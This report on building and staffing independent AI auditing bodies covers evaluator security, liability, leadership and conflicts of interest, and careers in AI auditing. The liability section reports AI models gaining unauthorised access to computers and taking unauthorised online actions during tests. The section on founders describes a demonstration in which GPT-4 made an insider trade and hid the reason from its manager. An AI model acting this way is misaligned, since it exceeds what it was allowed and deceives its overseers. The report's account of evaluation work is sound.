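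Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming a consortium for work that needs several kinds of expertise. This lets a small biology group take part without hiring its own accountants and lawyers. OpenAI's pilots involve METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. If four bodies each report on their own part, readers may assume that together they have covered everything, so a lead auditor would have to say what nobody had checked.

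### Keeping the auditor secure

An auditor that works with several AI companies holds each company's secrets. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. Only the people evaluating an unreleased model may see its output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". They use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

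New staff at METR practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on a room display or a bet on a public forecasting site about something they know privately. Even denying that METR has access to one model can reveal which others it has access to.

The policy also restricts what staff may say about AI companies. They may make specific criticisms based on public information. But they should avoid sweeping claims outside official statements, such as that no company is close to building a certain kind of system, because these could reveal what METR has seen. The rule may also stop worried researchers from speaking up, so METR needs a reliable way to turn private concerns into official warnings.

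In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a login key for publicly available models from a researcher's personal server and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because it often runs huge tests, and because the developer had supplied the credits free, so there was no bill or spending limit to alert it.

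In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR had separately exposed a database of unpublished results by mistake, and the database wrongly included some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the fault. METR believes no sensitive information reached the attackers in either incident, but treated both as near misses.

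METR already had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers the design of security controls at one point in time but not whether people follow them in the months afterwards. After the incidents, METR hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer, bought more help from outside consultants and separated its public systems from its internal ones. It also showed its account of the incidents to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes. The disclosure is evidence of honesty, since outsiders would probably never have heard about the exposed database otherwise.

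Two full-time security staff at AVERI's average cost would take about $930,000 a year, or a ninth of what METR spent in 2024. A five-person auditor could hardly afford that, but it could instead do its most sensitive work on the company's premises and devices, as Transluce will at OpenAI, so that fewer secrets leave the company. The company might then be able to see which files the auditor opens, so the contract should forbid the company to monitor the auditor except for security.

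### Liability and insurance

An evaluator's tests can also harm people outside the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers after a configuration mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test, UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking so that the testers could measure what the models could do.

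The owner of a hacked computer might sue the evaluator, the AI company or both. A company could also sue over leaked secrets, and a customer over a report that wrongly reassured them. Insurers often cover these risks under separate policies, so an auditor insured against bad advice may not be covered if a model escapes from a test.

Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and AI companies to protect good-faith auditors through *safe harbours*, which shield people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. They would protect only auditors who follow established best practice, and they want someone to remain liable for any harm. Until such laws exist, an auditor can ask the company to cap the amount it could claim from the auditor and to share the cost of claims by others. A contract can't stop a third party from suing, and one $5 million claim would cost at least eight times the fee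 for a basic audit. An auditor therefore needs to arrange insurance before the first test and budget for the premium.

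## What must the leader of an AI auditing body know, and who must trust them?

Even with staff, money and insurance, an auditing body still needs a leader who can persuade an AI company to open its files and persuade the company's critics to believe the report. Few people find both easy, because the company and its critics want different things from that leader.

### What the job involves

A leader needs technical judgement most when deciding what a result means. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), the founder and chief executive of METR recalled a research engineer from Anthropic trying one of METR's tests for AI agents. The engineer spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed, instead of collecting easy points first, and scored zero. A capable model might do the same. A leader who doesn't see this may sign a report that says a model lacks an ability it has.

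Negotiation also depends on technical knowledge. METR has encouraged AI companies to publish policies on which safeguards they will add as their models improve. Barnes told Filan that the same request could cost some companies much more than others. Google, for example, already had a team with isolated machines for protected Gmail data, while OpenAI did not. A leader who knows this can drop costly demands and insist on the ones that matter. Apollo Research considered the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to its agreement with OpenAI, so it could say publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the project.

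Managing researchers is hard when companies keep trying to hire them. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Barnes said that people she considered fairly senior had chosen companies over METR because they wanted more senior mentors, when METR had wanted them to be the mentors. She also disliked competing with companies that took candidates out to dinner and made offers that expired within a day. An early METR advert for an engineering lead combined technical strategy and code review with hiring and management, so even a manager below Barnes needed several of these skills.

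Fundraising takes time away from a leader's other work, and Barnes said this was partly why more money would help METR. Money also lets an auditor refuse a client. Because METR runs on donations, it can decide that testing a particular model isn't important enough and work on something else. Even a brave leader can't easily do that if they need the next fee to pay salaries.

Finally, a leader has to explain uncertain findings to people who would prefer simple ones. METR's best-known chart shows the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Many people mistake this for how long an AI can work alone. The Transcript Desk published one interview with Barnes and her colleague David Rein as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. Correcting a misreading is awkward when the misreading brings the organisation attention.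 Barnes compared METR to the people who measure air quality in a chicken barn, rather than those who write angry letters about the chickens.

### Closed networks and brokers

Sociologists use the term *social capital* for the trust, reputation and relationships that help people get things done. An audit leader needs it to get access, staff and money, and to be heard. Two theories explain where it comes from, and they imply nearly opposite advice about what kind of network to build.

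James Coleman argued in 1988 that trust grows in closed networks, where the people who deal with you also know one another. He gave the example of New York diamond merchants, who would hand a bag of stones to another merchant to inspect in private, without insurance or a contract. The merchants belonged to a close religious community, so anyone who stole a stone would have lost friends, family ties and business.

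Many AI evaluators and company researchers in the San Francisco area share friends, former employers and even offices. If an evaluator leaked a company's secrets, other companies would soon hear about it and refuse to work with that evaluator. So a company can trust an evaluator with these ties sooner than it could trust a stranger.

But closed networks mainly protect their members. The merchants' honesty with one another didn't guarantee that they would be honest with someone buying a ring. A community that punishes leaks won't necessarily punish an evaluator who keeps quiet about a flaw, and might even punish one who publishes it.

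Ronald Burt emphasised the gaps between groups, which he called *structural holes*. A *broker* links two groups that rarely talk, and can bring each one ideas it wouldn't otherwise hear. In Burt's 2004 study of managers at a large American electronics company, those with contacts in separate groups tended to earn more and get better evaluations, and senior managers rated their ideas more highly. This doesn't prove that the contacts caused the success, since able managers may also find it easier to make contacts.

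An auditor is almost by definition a broker between the company and the public, because it reports on things that only the company can otherwise see. A broker benefits from keeping the two sides apart. If outside scientists could read the evidence themselves, they would depend less on the auditor's judgement, so the auditor has a selfish reason to resist publishing it, even when the company would allow it.

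Burt also found a weakness in closed networks. In *Bandwidth and Echo* (2001), he argued that people tend to tell a listener stories that fit what the listener already thinks. Shared friends therefore strengthen both trust and distrust without making either more accurate. If twenty people in a small community praise an evaluator, they may be repeating the opinions of two or three.

An audit leader needs the trust of at least five groups:

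| Group | What they must trust the leader to do | What could persuade them |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Keep secrets and get the facts right | Earlier projects without leaks or careless mistakes |
| Sceptics | Publish what a company would rather hide | Unwelcome findings already published |
| Researchers | Choose worthwhile projects and defend honest results | The leader's own research, and what former staff say |
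| Funders | Spend money well and admit failures | Published work and clear accounts |
| Officials | Give advice they can use, without a hidden agenda | Good answers that don't change with the party in power |

A closed network helps most with companies and researchers, who can ask people they know about the leader. Sceptics usually don't know or don't trust those people, so the leader has to give sceptics evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's recommendation.

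### How six leaders got started

**Beth Barnes (METR)** had good connections from the beginning. She worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting AI progress, then at OpenAI on ways to supervise models (METR, *Beth Barnes*). In summer 2022 she joined the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit run by Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team (METR, *Paul Christiano*). Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had backed the centre.

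Barnes says OpenAI approached her team about GPT-4 through its general programme for outside testers. It is hard to know how much her old job at OpenAI helped, but the company almost certainly knew about it. Emma Abele joined her in March 2023 and helped make the project an independent non-profit, according to METR's *Emma Abele*. METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED.

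**Miles Brundage (AVERI)** worked at a US government energy research agency before his doctorate, and later at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to MATS's *Miles Brundage*. He then spent seven years at OpenAI, where he led policy research. He told Kahn he had learned there that nobody forced companies to work with outside experts. Before starting AVERI, he had proposed third-party auditing in a paper with many co-authors, so he had allies. Brundage lists Halcyon Futures, Fathom and Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name) among AVERI's funders, and says no donor provides most of its funding.

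**Jacob Steinhardt (Transluce)** is a Berkeley professor who had worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. He founded Transluce in 2024 with Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT. Their academic reputations and their software for examining AI agents' behaviour probably did much to gain them access. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* says that employees of Anthropic supplied 32% of its revenue in 2025 and employees of OpenAI another 6%, all as unconditional donations. METR's current rules would have required it to refuse this money. Transluce had taken no money directly from AI developers and had done no paid evaluations.

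**Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research)** came from academic machine learning at Tübingen and research on AI trends at Epoch, now Epoch AI. Open Philanthropy was an early funder of Apollo. Apollo gained attention at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 with a demonstration in which GPT-4, acting as a trader in a simulation, made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid the reason from its manager. Researchers could run this test without a company's private files. Hobbhahn has since spoken about misaligned AI in the US Senate.

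**Dan Lahav**, who had been an AI researcher at IBM, co-founded Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, with Omer Nevo. He also co-wrote a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights from theft, which was useful to both AI companies and officials and may have helped persuade them that he understood their problems. Irregular's early money came from investors, including Sequoia Capital. In her 2025 interview, Barnes named Pattern Labs as a specialist that might suit some testing work better than METR.

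**Ian Hogarth (UK AISI)** had co-founded Songkick, a concert listings company, and invested in AI start-ups. In 2023 he wrote a widely read article calling for a slowdown in the race to build powerful AI. The British government soon chose him to chair its £100 million taskforce, which became the institute. Companies promised early access to their models because the prime minister had asked, so Hogarth didn't need to persuade each of them as a stranger.

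Three of these six people had worked at OpenAI, but the others had not worked for a leading AI developer, so such a job is evidently not essential. Open Philanthropy or its successor gave early funding to at least three of the organisations, which may matter as much as where the founders worked.

These careers are weak evidence of what helps a founder succeed, because they include only people who did. Suppose 100 people tried to start AI evaluators, 80 of them had ties to AI companies, and each had a 5% chance of success with or without ties. About five would probably succeed, four of them with ties. Someone who studied only those five might conclude that ties helped, even though they made no difference. To learn what helps, researchers would also have to study the founders who failed, and few of them leave a record.

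### Do the ties that win access lose the public?

*Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses how AVERI can stay close to the industry and still be independent of it. Barnes's career shows why this is difficult. When she left OpenAI in 2022, she signed an agreement not to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. She told Filan that she had understood it to allow true and reasonable criticism, and had later more or less forgotten about it. She also said it mattered little in practice, because separate confidentiality agreements already covered almost everything she knew privately.

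She may well be right about its effect on her. But for almost two years, people who read METR's comments on OpenAI could not have known that its founder had signed such a promise. She also held OpenAI shares for part of that time. She made a binding pledge to give 80% to charity, and had sold all the shares by the end of 2023.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticised the AI safety community more broadly in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They examined its online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk had merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. The paper predates most of the audits described here, so it is better evidence about where the auditors came from than about how they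 behave now.

More recent research suggests that the community is still fairly separate from others that study AI's harms. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 major AI conferences. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, which studies problems such as discrimination. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two fields. Burt would call the people who wrote those papers brokers, and there seem to be very few of them. The study doesn't show that AI safety researchers are to blame for the separation.

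In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applies the criticism to auditors, tracing connections among the 12 current members of the AI Evaluator Forum, AI companies and charities. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board, was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, which donates to AVERI. Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI, a research centre and a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors paid for charities that created the oil industry's inspectors.

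Gyges traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the funders expected the money to reach METR, but admits there is no proof. People also move between these organisations. Ajeya Cotra led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety before joining METR, according to *It's Crunch Time*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

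One reply from defenders is that people in this community studied dangerous AI before there was much money or prestige in it. Filan suggested to Barnes that strong convictions might help them notice things that others ignored, much as people with odd political views often know obscure facts. Barnes agreed only in part, and pointed out that people outside the community were doing good research too.

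Another reply is that former employees have sold their shares and donors have given theirs away. Bak-Coleman anticipates this and says he is concerned with the structure and how it looks more than with anyone's intentions. That is a reasonable point about independence in appearance. A map of connections is much weaker evidence about independence in fact, because it shows who could influence an audit but not whether they did.

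METR's record is some evidence that these ties haven't had much influence on its main conclusions. In 2026 it twice reported that Anthropic's evidence about risk was inadequate, when a captured auditor could have been much kinder. METR might still have been harsher without the ties, but outsiders have no way to check this.

The critics also disagree about the direction of the bias. Gyges worries that METR will be too gentle with its friends at Anthropic. Bak-Coleman dismisses claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as the work of cranks, so he has reason to worry that the community exaggerates. An evaluator could have both faults, overstating the danger from AI in general while understating one company's failings. A severe report about Anthropic would reassure Gyges but might confirm Bak-Coleman's suspicions.

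Nobody seems to have measured how much these ties reduce public trust. The two bloggers who criticise them make good arguments, but that doesn't show how many people share their view, and most people have probably never heard of METR. The criticism still matters because officials, journalists and companies' lawyers will read it when an audit becomes controversial.

Companies have also begun to choose evaluators from outside this community. Anthropic is working with the consulting firm Accenture, and by October 2026 was in early talks with Hugging Face. But an outsider may have a different conflict of interest. In December 2025 Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators placed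 inside a company should have no other significant commercial business with it. Accenture seems to fail this condition, while METR seems to meet it despite its social ties.

### How to supply the ties a founder lacks

Burt found that outsiders can borrow social capital from a well-placed colleague. In his 1998 study of managers at a large American technology company, women and junior men were promoted earlier when they relied on such a colleague's contacts than when they tried to build a broker's network of their own. He thought colleagues were reluctant to accept them as brokers until someone established had vouched for them. Barnes similarly started her project under Christiano. The result comes from one company decades ago, but it suggests that a new founder should look for an established partner before trying to build a large network.

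A former hospital safety inspector who wanted to audit AI companies might have officials' trust and know how organisations hide their failures, but have never tested a model and know nobody at Anthropic. She would need a co-founder with technical skill, and a former AI company researcher could also explain what to ask for in a negotiation. They could begin by testing open models, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen, because nobody has to grant them access. Publishing their methods and a few results that other people can repeat would help them more than an introduction when they approach a company.

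The co-founders should divide the work according to their ties to the companies they audit. The former researcher could lead negotiations with most companies, but the inspector should have the final say on conclusions about the researcher's old employer. She will need to learn enough to question the technical work, or she would only be approving her co-founder's decisions.

If a researcher leaves OpenAI to start an auditor, companies will take his calls, but sceptics may think he is still part of the industry. He could appoint a board on which most members have never worked for an AI company or depended on the auditor's donors. It might include a consumer advocate, a retired financial auditor and an academic critic of the industry. Friends with impressive titles would add little, because sceptics would see them as part of the same network.

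Such a board should be able to read the contract, see which findings changed after the company's review, and refuse a client. Members with ties to a company could still contribute their knowledge. Bak-Coleman points to American guidelines on heart disease, whose rules let an expert with a relevant financial tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

Advisers are easier to recruit and can fill more specific gaps. AVERI's advisers include Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who has long argued for licensed private regulators. They give Brundage links to officials and academics that a former OpenAI employee might not have. But advisers usually can't overrule the leader, and may hear about a bad contract only after the leader has signed it. AVERI's board has more authority, but one of its members, Mike McCormick,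 runs Halcyon Futures, which funds AVERI. His presence may make the board better informed, but it won't do much to reassure people who distrust the funders.

No single leader is likely to satisfy every group, so in its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to use several evaluators with different expertise and views, and to let them disagree publicly. If METR and an evaluator with no links to its community independently reached the same conclusion, a sceptic would find it much harder to attribute that conclusion to METR's friendships.

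Leaders can also ask outsiders to review their conflicts of interest. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to do this publicly. Accountants know little about testing AI, but they have decades of experience judging who is too close to a client. According to Bak-Coleman, METR's staff are supposed to write down a conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. Staff can only guess how an outsider would answer, so METR could have the accounting firm read what they wrote and answer the question itself.

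## How do people get into AI auditing?

AI auditing has no standard qualification, so employers decide for themselves who can do the work. Nobody seems to have published a study of which recruits become good auditors. Job adverts reliably show what employers ask for, but not what makes a good auditor. Employers' advice on how to prepare is opinion, although it comes from the people who do the hiring.

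### What employers want and how they test for it

The specialist evaluators mostly want people who can build tests and interpret messy results. For its main technical post, METR (2026) asks for machine learning research experience and strong software engineering skills. The main requirements in Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer* advert are Python, data analysis, clear writing and a habit of experimenting with AI tools. Apollo doesn't require a formal background or industry experience, and welcomes self-taught candidates.

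The British government's AI Security Institute recruits more like a university. Its advert for the *Misuse Red Team*, which attacks models' safeguards, lists peer-reviewed papers and hands-on research with language models among the desired experience, though the institute doesn't expect every applicant to have all of it. AVERI wants applicants for its *Security Research Engineer* post to have built software that went into real use, and to have "high integrity and discretion".

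Professional firms put more weight on years of experience. Deloitte's *AI Management Systems Audit Manager* needs at least five years in information technology or data protection, one year with AI, and experience of auditing management systems. PwC's *AI Governance Sr. Manager* needs a degree and eight years' experience. PwC prefers candidates who have tested AI models but doesn't require it.

| Employer and post | Pay | Selection |
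|---|---|---|
| METR, technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 | Coding screen, work tests, interviews, trial of about two days |
| Apollo Research, evaluations | £100,000–£200,000 | Take-home test of about 2.5 hours, three technical interviews, interview with the chief executive |
| AI Security Institute, misuse red team | £65,000–£145,000 | Technical assessment, research and behavioural interviews, final interview with senior leaders |
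| AVERI, security research | $220,000–$330,000 | Not described |
| Deloitte, audit manager | $161,925–$269,875 | Not described |
| PwC, senior manager | $119,000–$299,930 | Not described |

METR says in its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advert that it judges candidates "primarily through work tests". It pays for these tests and for the trial, subject to visa rules. An older METR form describes trials of one to four weeks, which few people with a job could manage. Apollo Research's technical interviews resemble the work, and it doesn't use general coding puzzles.

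Work tests help applicants who have never worked for a famous employer, but contacts still matter, as METR's referral bonuses suggest. According to METR's *Privacy Notice*, its staff may keep notes on possible recruits they find through published research, professional profiles or referrals. Publishing good work gives someone without contacts another way to get noticed.

Government jobs can have nationality and residence requirements. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, but other staff must meet civil service nationality rules. Some posts also require security vetting. The lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten.

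### From machine learning

Machine learning engineers and researchers already know how to run experiments and work out why a model produced a strange result. They usually lack experience of auditing an organisation, including writing a conclusion that a company's lawyers would try to challenge.

People who want to become AI auditors can practise on a company's published risk report by listing its main claims and the evidence that would support or undermine each one. An experienced auditor could then point out what they missed.

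Aspiring auditors can best prove their skill publicly with an evaluation that other people can rerun. Apollo Research suggests building tests of AI agents in Inspect, a free software framework from UK AISI. Beginners can start smaller. Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* advert recommends running existing tests in Inspect and using the results to compare models. It would also help to publish the transcripts where the test went wrong and explain which abilities it might miss, since an auditor has to do both.

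Software engineers can get into AI auditing without a research background. In its advert for a cloud infrastructure engineer, METR asks for at least eight years' experience with cloud systems but treats familiarity with AI safety as a bonus. The post pays $285,548 to $428,581.

### From security testing

Security testers are used to looking for weaknesses within agreed limits and reporting them without helping criminals. These skills carry over well to AI auditing, and UK AISI counts experience of attacking any kind of system as an advantage. Evaluators also hire security staff to protect themselves. METR offers $328,000 to $579,000 for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, more than for its main technical post.

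Security testers who move into AI auditing need to learn more statistics and machine learning. An attack on conventional software often works every time, but a request that gets past a model's safeguards once may fail on the next ten attempts. A tester therefore has to estimate how often an attack works, and check whether small changes make it work again after the company has released a fix.

A tester could prove these skills by finding a weakness in a model's safeguards, reporting it privately, and later publishing how often the attack worked before and after the fix. Open models are the safest place to start. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI companies' terms of service can make honest researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action.

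### From financial, safety or compliance auditing

Professional auditors know how to choose a sample, question people who are reluctant to answer, and keep records that someone else can check. They are also used to rules on independence. But many couldn't tell whether a test was capable of finding a dangerous ability in an AI model.

Firms already hire auditors to check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI risks. Schellman's profile *Megan Sajewski* describes an auditor who worked as a senior associate in attest services, joined Schellman in 2023 and became an ISO 42001 lead auditor. Some of the work is on contract, such as RSI Security's *AI Governance Lead Auditor (ISO/IEC 42001)*, a remote, project-based post in which the auditor sometimes has to work while the accreditation body watches.

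This work is a good way to learn about AI governance but may involve little testing of frontier models. An auditor who wants to test them should learn enough Python to run an evaluation and read its transcripts, then work with a technical partner. They could publish an audit plan for one AI company's safety framework, something few machine learning researchers could write well alone. The plan would set out the records, interviews and tests needed to check each promise.

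Some specialist bodies want these skills too. AVERI's *Expression of Interest* lists auditing and standards among the backgrounds it draws on. It asks for up to 200 words on the applicant's proudest achievement and reasons for applying, and gives less weight to formal credentials. *Project Manager, Pilot Audits*, advertised on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, is a post running pilot AI audits from start to finish, including assessing evidence. A former financial auditor might suit it better than a machine learning researcher.

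### From policy or law

Policy and legal researchers can turn a vague promise into a requirement that someone can check, and can spot a contract term that would stop an auditor from publishing. But they often lack the technical knowledge to tell whether a requirement is feasible. For example, no auditor could meet a requirement to "confirm the model is safe".

METR's *Michael Chen* profile describes a move from technical work to policy. Chen worked on cloud infrastructure and AI applications at the payments company Stripe, contributed to research on deception and hazardous knowledge in language models, and then joined METR's policy staff. He has since left METR.

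There are fewer posts for lawyers than for engineers, but evaluators have begun to create legal roles. *Apollo Research (AI Safety Evals) is hiring across Evals, Governance and Ops* (Joping, 2025) announced the organisation's first post in Washington and a post for its first legal and compliance manager, who could later become its in-house lawyer.

A lawyer could show their ability by working with an engineer to write a checklist of evidence for each duty in the Illinois law on AI audits. The engineer would point out any item that no existing test could satisfy. The checklist would also help whoever does the first audits under that law in 2028.

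### Fellowships and where they lead

MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, pairs fellows with mentors. These include Brundage and have included staff of METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI. The summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and offered a $15,000 stipend, housing and $12,000 for computing, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Other options include ARENA, a course in machine learning engineering for AI safety, and the policy fellowships run by the research centre GovAI.

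Getting into MATS is hard. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in summer 2026, or about 18 per place. MATS used a language model to reject applicants who clearly fell short and to score the rest. For experimental research, it calculated the score as follows:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied each applicant's research skills score by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring area and 0.6 for distant experience. An applicant with 80 points on every measure would score 80 with directly relevant research but 64 with research in a distant field. About 600 people went on to apply to particular mentors. Given this weighting, a small project on the mentor's subject may help an experienced researcher from another field more than another paper in their old field.

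MATS reports that about 80% of its 446 alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded organisations in the field. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow, as saying that Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

Some groups of fellows have done less well. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reported that 22% of that group were doing PhDs and that 17% had not found work by December 2024. Most had wanted to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so. The percentages would fit a group of only 18 people, so they are weak evidence of a typical fellow's chances.

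MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 responses. Asked how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded that contacts and credentials mattered more than skills. Skills were the most common single answer, so this conclusion holds only if the other three are added together.

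The survey's employment figures are harder to use. They list 94% of one group of 18 at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier companies, so the categories must overlap or contain mistakes. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

These figures don't show how many fellows would have found similar work without MATS. People who can beat 17 others to a place would probably have done well anyway. MATS seems aware of this, because its *Impact Analyst* advert is for someone to measure the programme's effect against what would have happened otherwise. The figures also don't show how many alumni became auditors, since "AI safety" covers many other kinds of work.

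### Are certificates worth having?

ISACA, a professional association for information technology auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. The certificate covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques, according to ISACA's *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*. Check Point's *ISACA AAIA* says the exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts 150 minutes, with a pass mark of 450 on a scale from 200 to 800.

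To take ISACA's certificate for AI auditors, candidates must already hold either CISA, its older certificate for information systems auditors, or one of several accounting and internal audit qualifications. Those without CISA must also have a role in technology auditing or advice. Most machine learning researchers are therefore not eligible.

None of the METR, Apollo Research, AVERI and UK AISI posts in the table requires an audit certificate. Deloitte prefers candidates with CISA, a lead auditor certificate for the security standard ISO 27001, or something comparable, but doesn't name the AI audit certificate. PwC names no certificate. Schellman's *Senior Associate, SOC* advert requires staff to earn certificates on the job, including an ISO lead auditor qualification by their second year.

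A certificate is useful for someone who wants to join a professional firm, and the firm may also pay for it. Someone who wants to test frontier models would do better to spend those hours on a public evaluation. A multiple-choice exam can test whether a candidate knows what good evidence looks like, but not whether they can draw out an ability that a model doesn't normally show.

That could change if regulators start requiring qualifications. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and extra endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, so newcomers could learn that way.

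### Academics as part-time auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want to train graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors to audit alongside their academic work. Many already have the technical skills and could use the income. Recruiting from universities might also be the quickest way to find enough auditors with no stake in the companies.

This proposal is untested. Academics want to publish, but an audit contract may forbid them to write about what they saw. A student who hopes to work for an AI company has a conflict of interest, as any evaluator with that hope would. Teaching also makes it hard to clear three days at short notice to test a model before its release.

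Part-time academics would be well suited to designing tests in advance, repeating a sample of another evaluator's work or checking its statistics. Someone working full time would still need to negotiate with the company and follow up unexpected findings.

### Should a future auditor work at an AI company first?

Someone who has worked at a frontier company knows which records exist, who makes the decisions and which safeguards staff tend to bypass. They may also have trained large models. According to its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, Apollo Research values experience of training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That experience is hard to get at frontier scale outside a frontier company.

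Unsold shares and cooling-off rules can limit which audits a former employee of an AI company may work on. Employees should have a lawyer read any agreement that would limit what they can say about the company after they leave.

They may also never leave. Pay is high, colleagues become friends, and there is always another important model to finish. Two of the early fellows in the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* described their current work as pretraining at Anthropic, which means building the basic abilities of new models, but two people are too few to show how common such a move is. Even a modest yearly chance of deciding to stay for good adds up. At 20% a year, a plan to leave after two years would fail 36% of the time, and a plan to leave after four years would fail 59% of the time.

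Auditors can now learn some of the same things without joining a company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends that auditors be as technically qualified as the company's own experts and learn its systems, methods and standards before they start the audit. Outside auditors would need to work with the company for an extended period and see its source code and training materials. METR's and Transluce's placements inside companies already offer some of this experience.

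For most people, an evaluator or government institute seems the better first choice if it offers them a job. A company makes more sense for someone who needs a skill that no auditor can teach and who decides in advance when to leave. This is a judgement, because no published data compare the later careers of people who took the two routes.

### From a first project to running an auditing body

If a software engineer with no experience of AI evaluation wants to lead an auditing body one day, she could take the following steps. These steps are based on employers' job adverts and on how recent audits worked, and nobody has tested whether this order is best.

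1. **She runs an existing evaluation on two open models.** She changes the prompts and tools, and publishes how much the scores move. If a stranger can repeat her results, and she didn't mind reading hundreds of transcripts, a larger project is worth the time.
2. **She builds a test for one danger with an expert in it.** A fellowship would help, but she could also do this in her spare time. She is ready to apply for jobs once an experienced evaluator has criticised the test and she has fixed the main faults. A paid work test will then give her a fairly cheap second opinion.
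3. **She joins an evaluator and learns the whole audit.** Besides running tests, she asks to sit in on interviews and contract negotiations. She can start to lead when her findings have survived both the company's factual check and a colleague's attempt to overturn them.
4. **She leads a small audit under an experienced reviewer.** The best evidence that she can lead larger ones is that a second evaluator repeats some of the work and reaches similar conclusions. She should also have defended an unwelcome finding or, if there was none, explained clearly what her audit could have missed.
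5. **She runs a team.** Before heading an organisation, she needs to have hired people who stayed, kept to a budget and turned down a bad contract term. A good technical record doesn't show that she can do these things.

Someone can lead an AI auditing organisation without founding one. An existing body may need a new head, and it would already have contracts, security staff and a reputation.

Starting an audit organisation is also expensive. At AVERI's planned cost per person, a team of six would cost about $2.8 million a year, and a basic audit brings in roughly $450,000. The new organisation would need to sell more than six audits a year to cover its costs, and only six companies have signed the White House accord. Donations could fill the gap, but established evaluators are asking many of the same donors for money.

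MATS added a track for founding organisations and building the field to its autumn 2026 programme, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni have co-founded something, but that figure doesn't account for how many of those organisations survived, so it is little reason for encouragement.

Joining is probably better than founding if any of these is true:

- An existing evaluator would do the same work if it had one more good person.
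- The founder has never taken an audit from contract to report.
- Nobody with the skills the founder lacks has agreed to join full time.
- The plan depends on access that no company or regulator has offered.
- One donor or client could close the organisation by leaving.

A new organisation is easier to justify when existing ones can't do the work, for example because they have a conflict of interest, lack a whole area of expertise, or are the ones whose audits need checking. A would-be founder can find out by first taking the idea to two or three of them. If they say they would do it but are short of staff, she should ask for a job. If they say they could never do it credibly, she has a much better reason to start something new.
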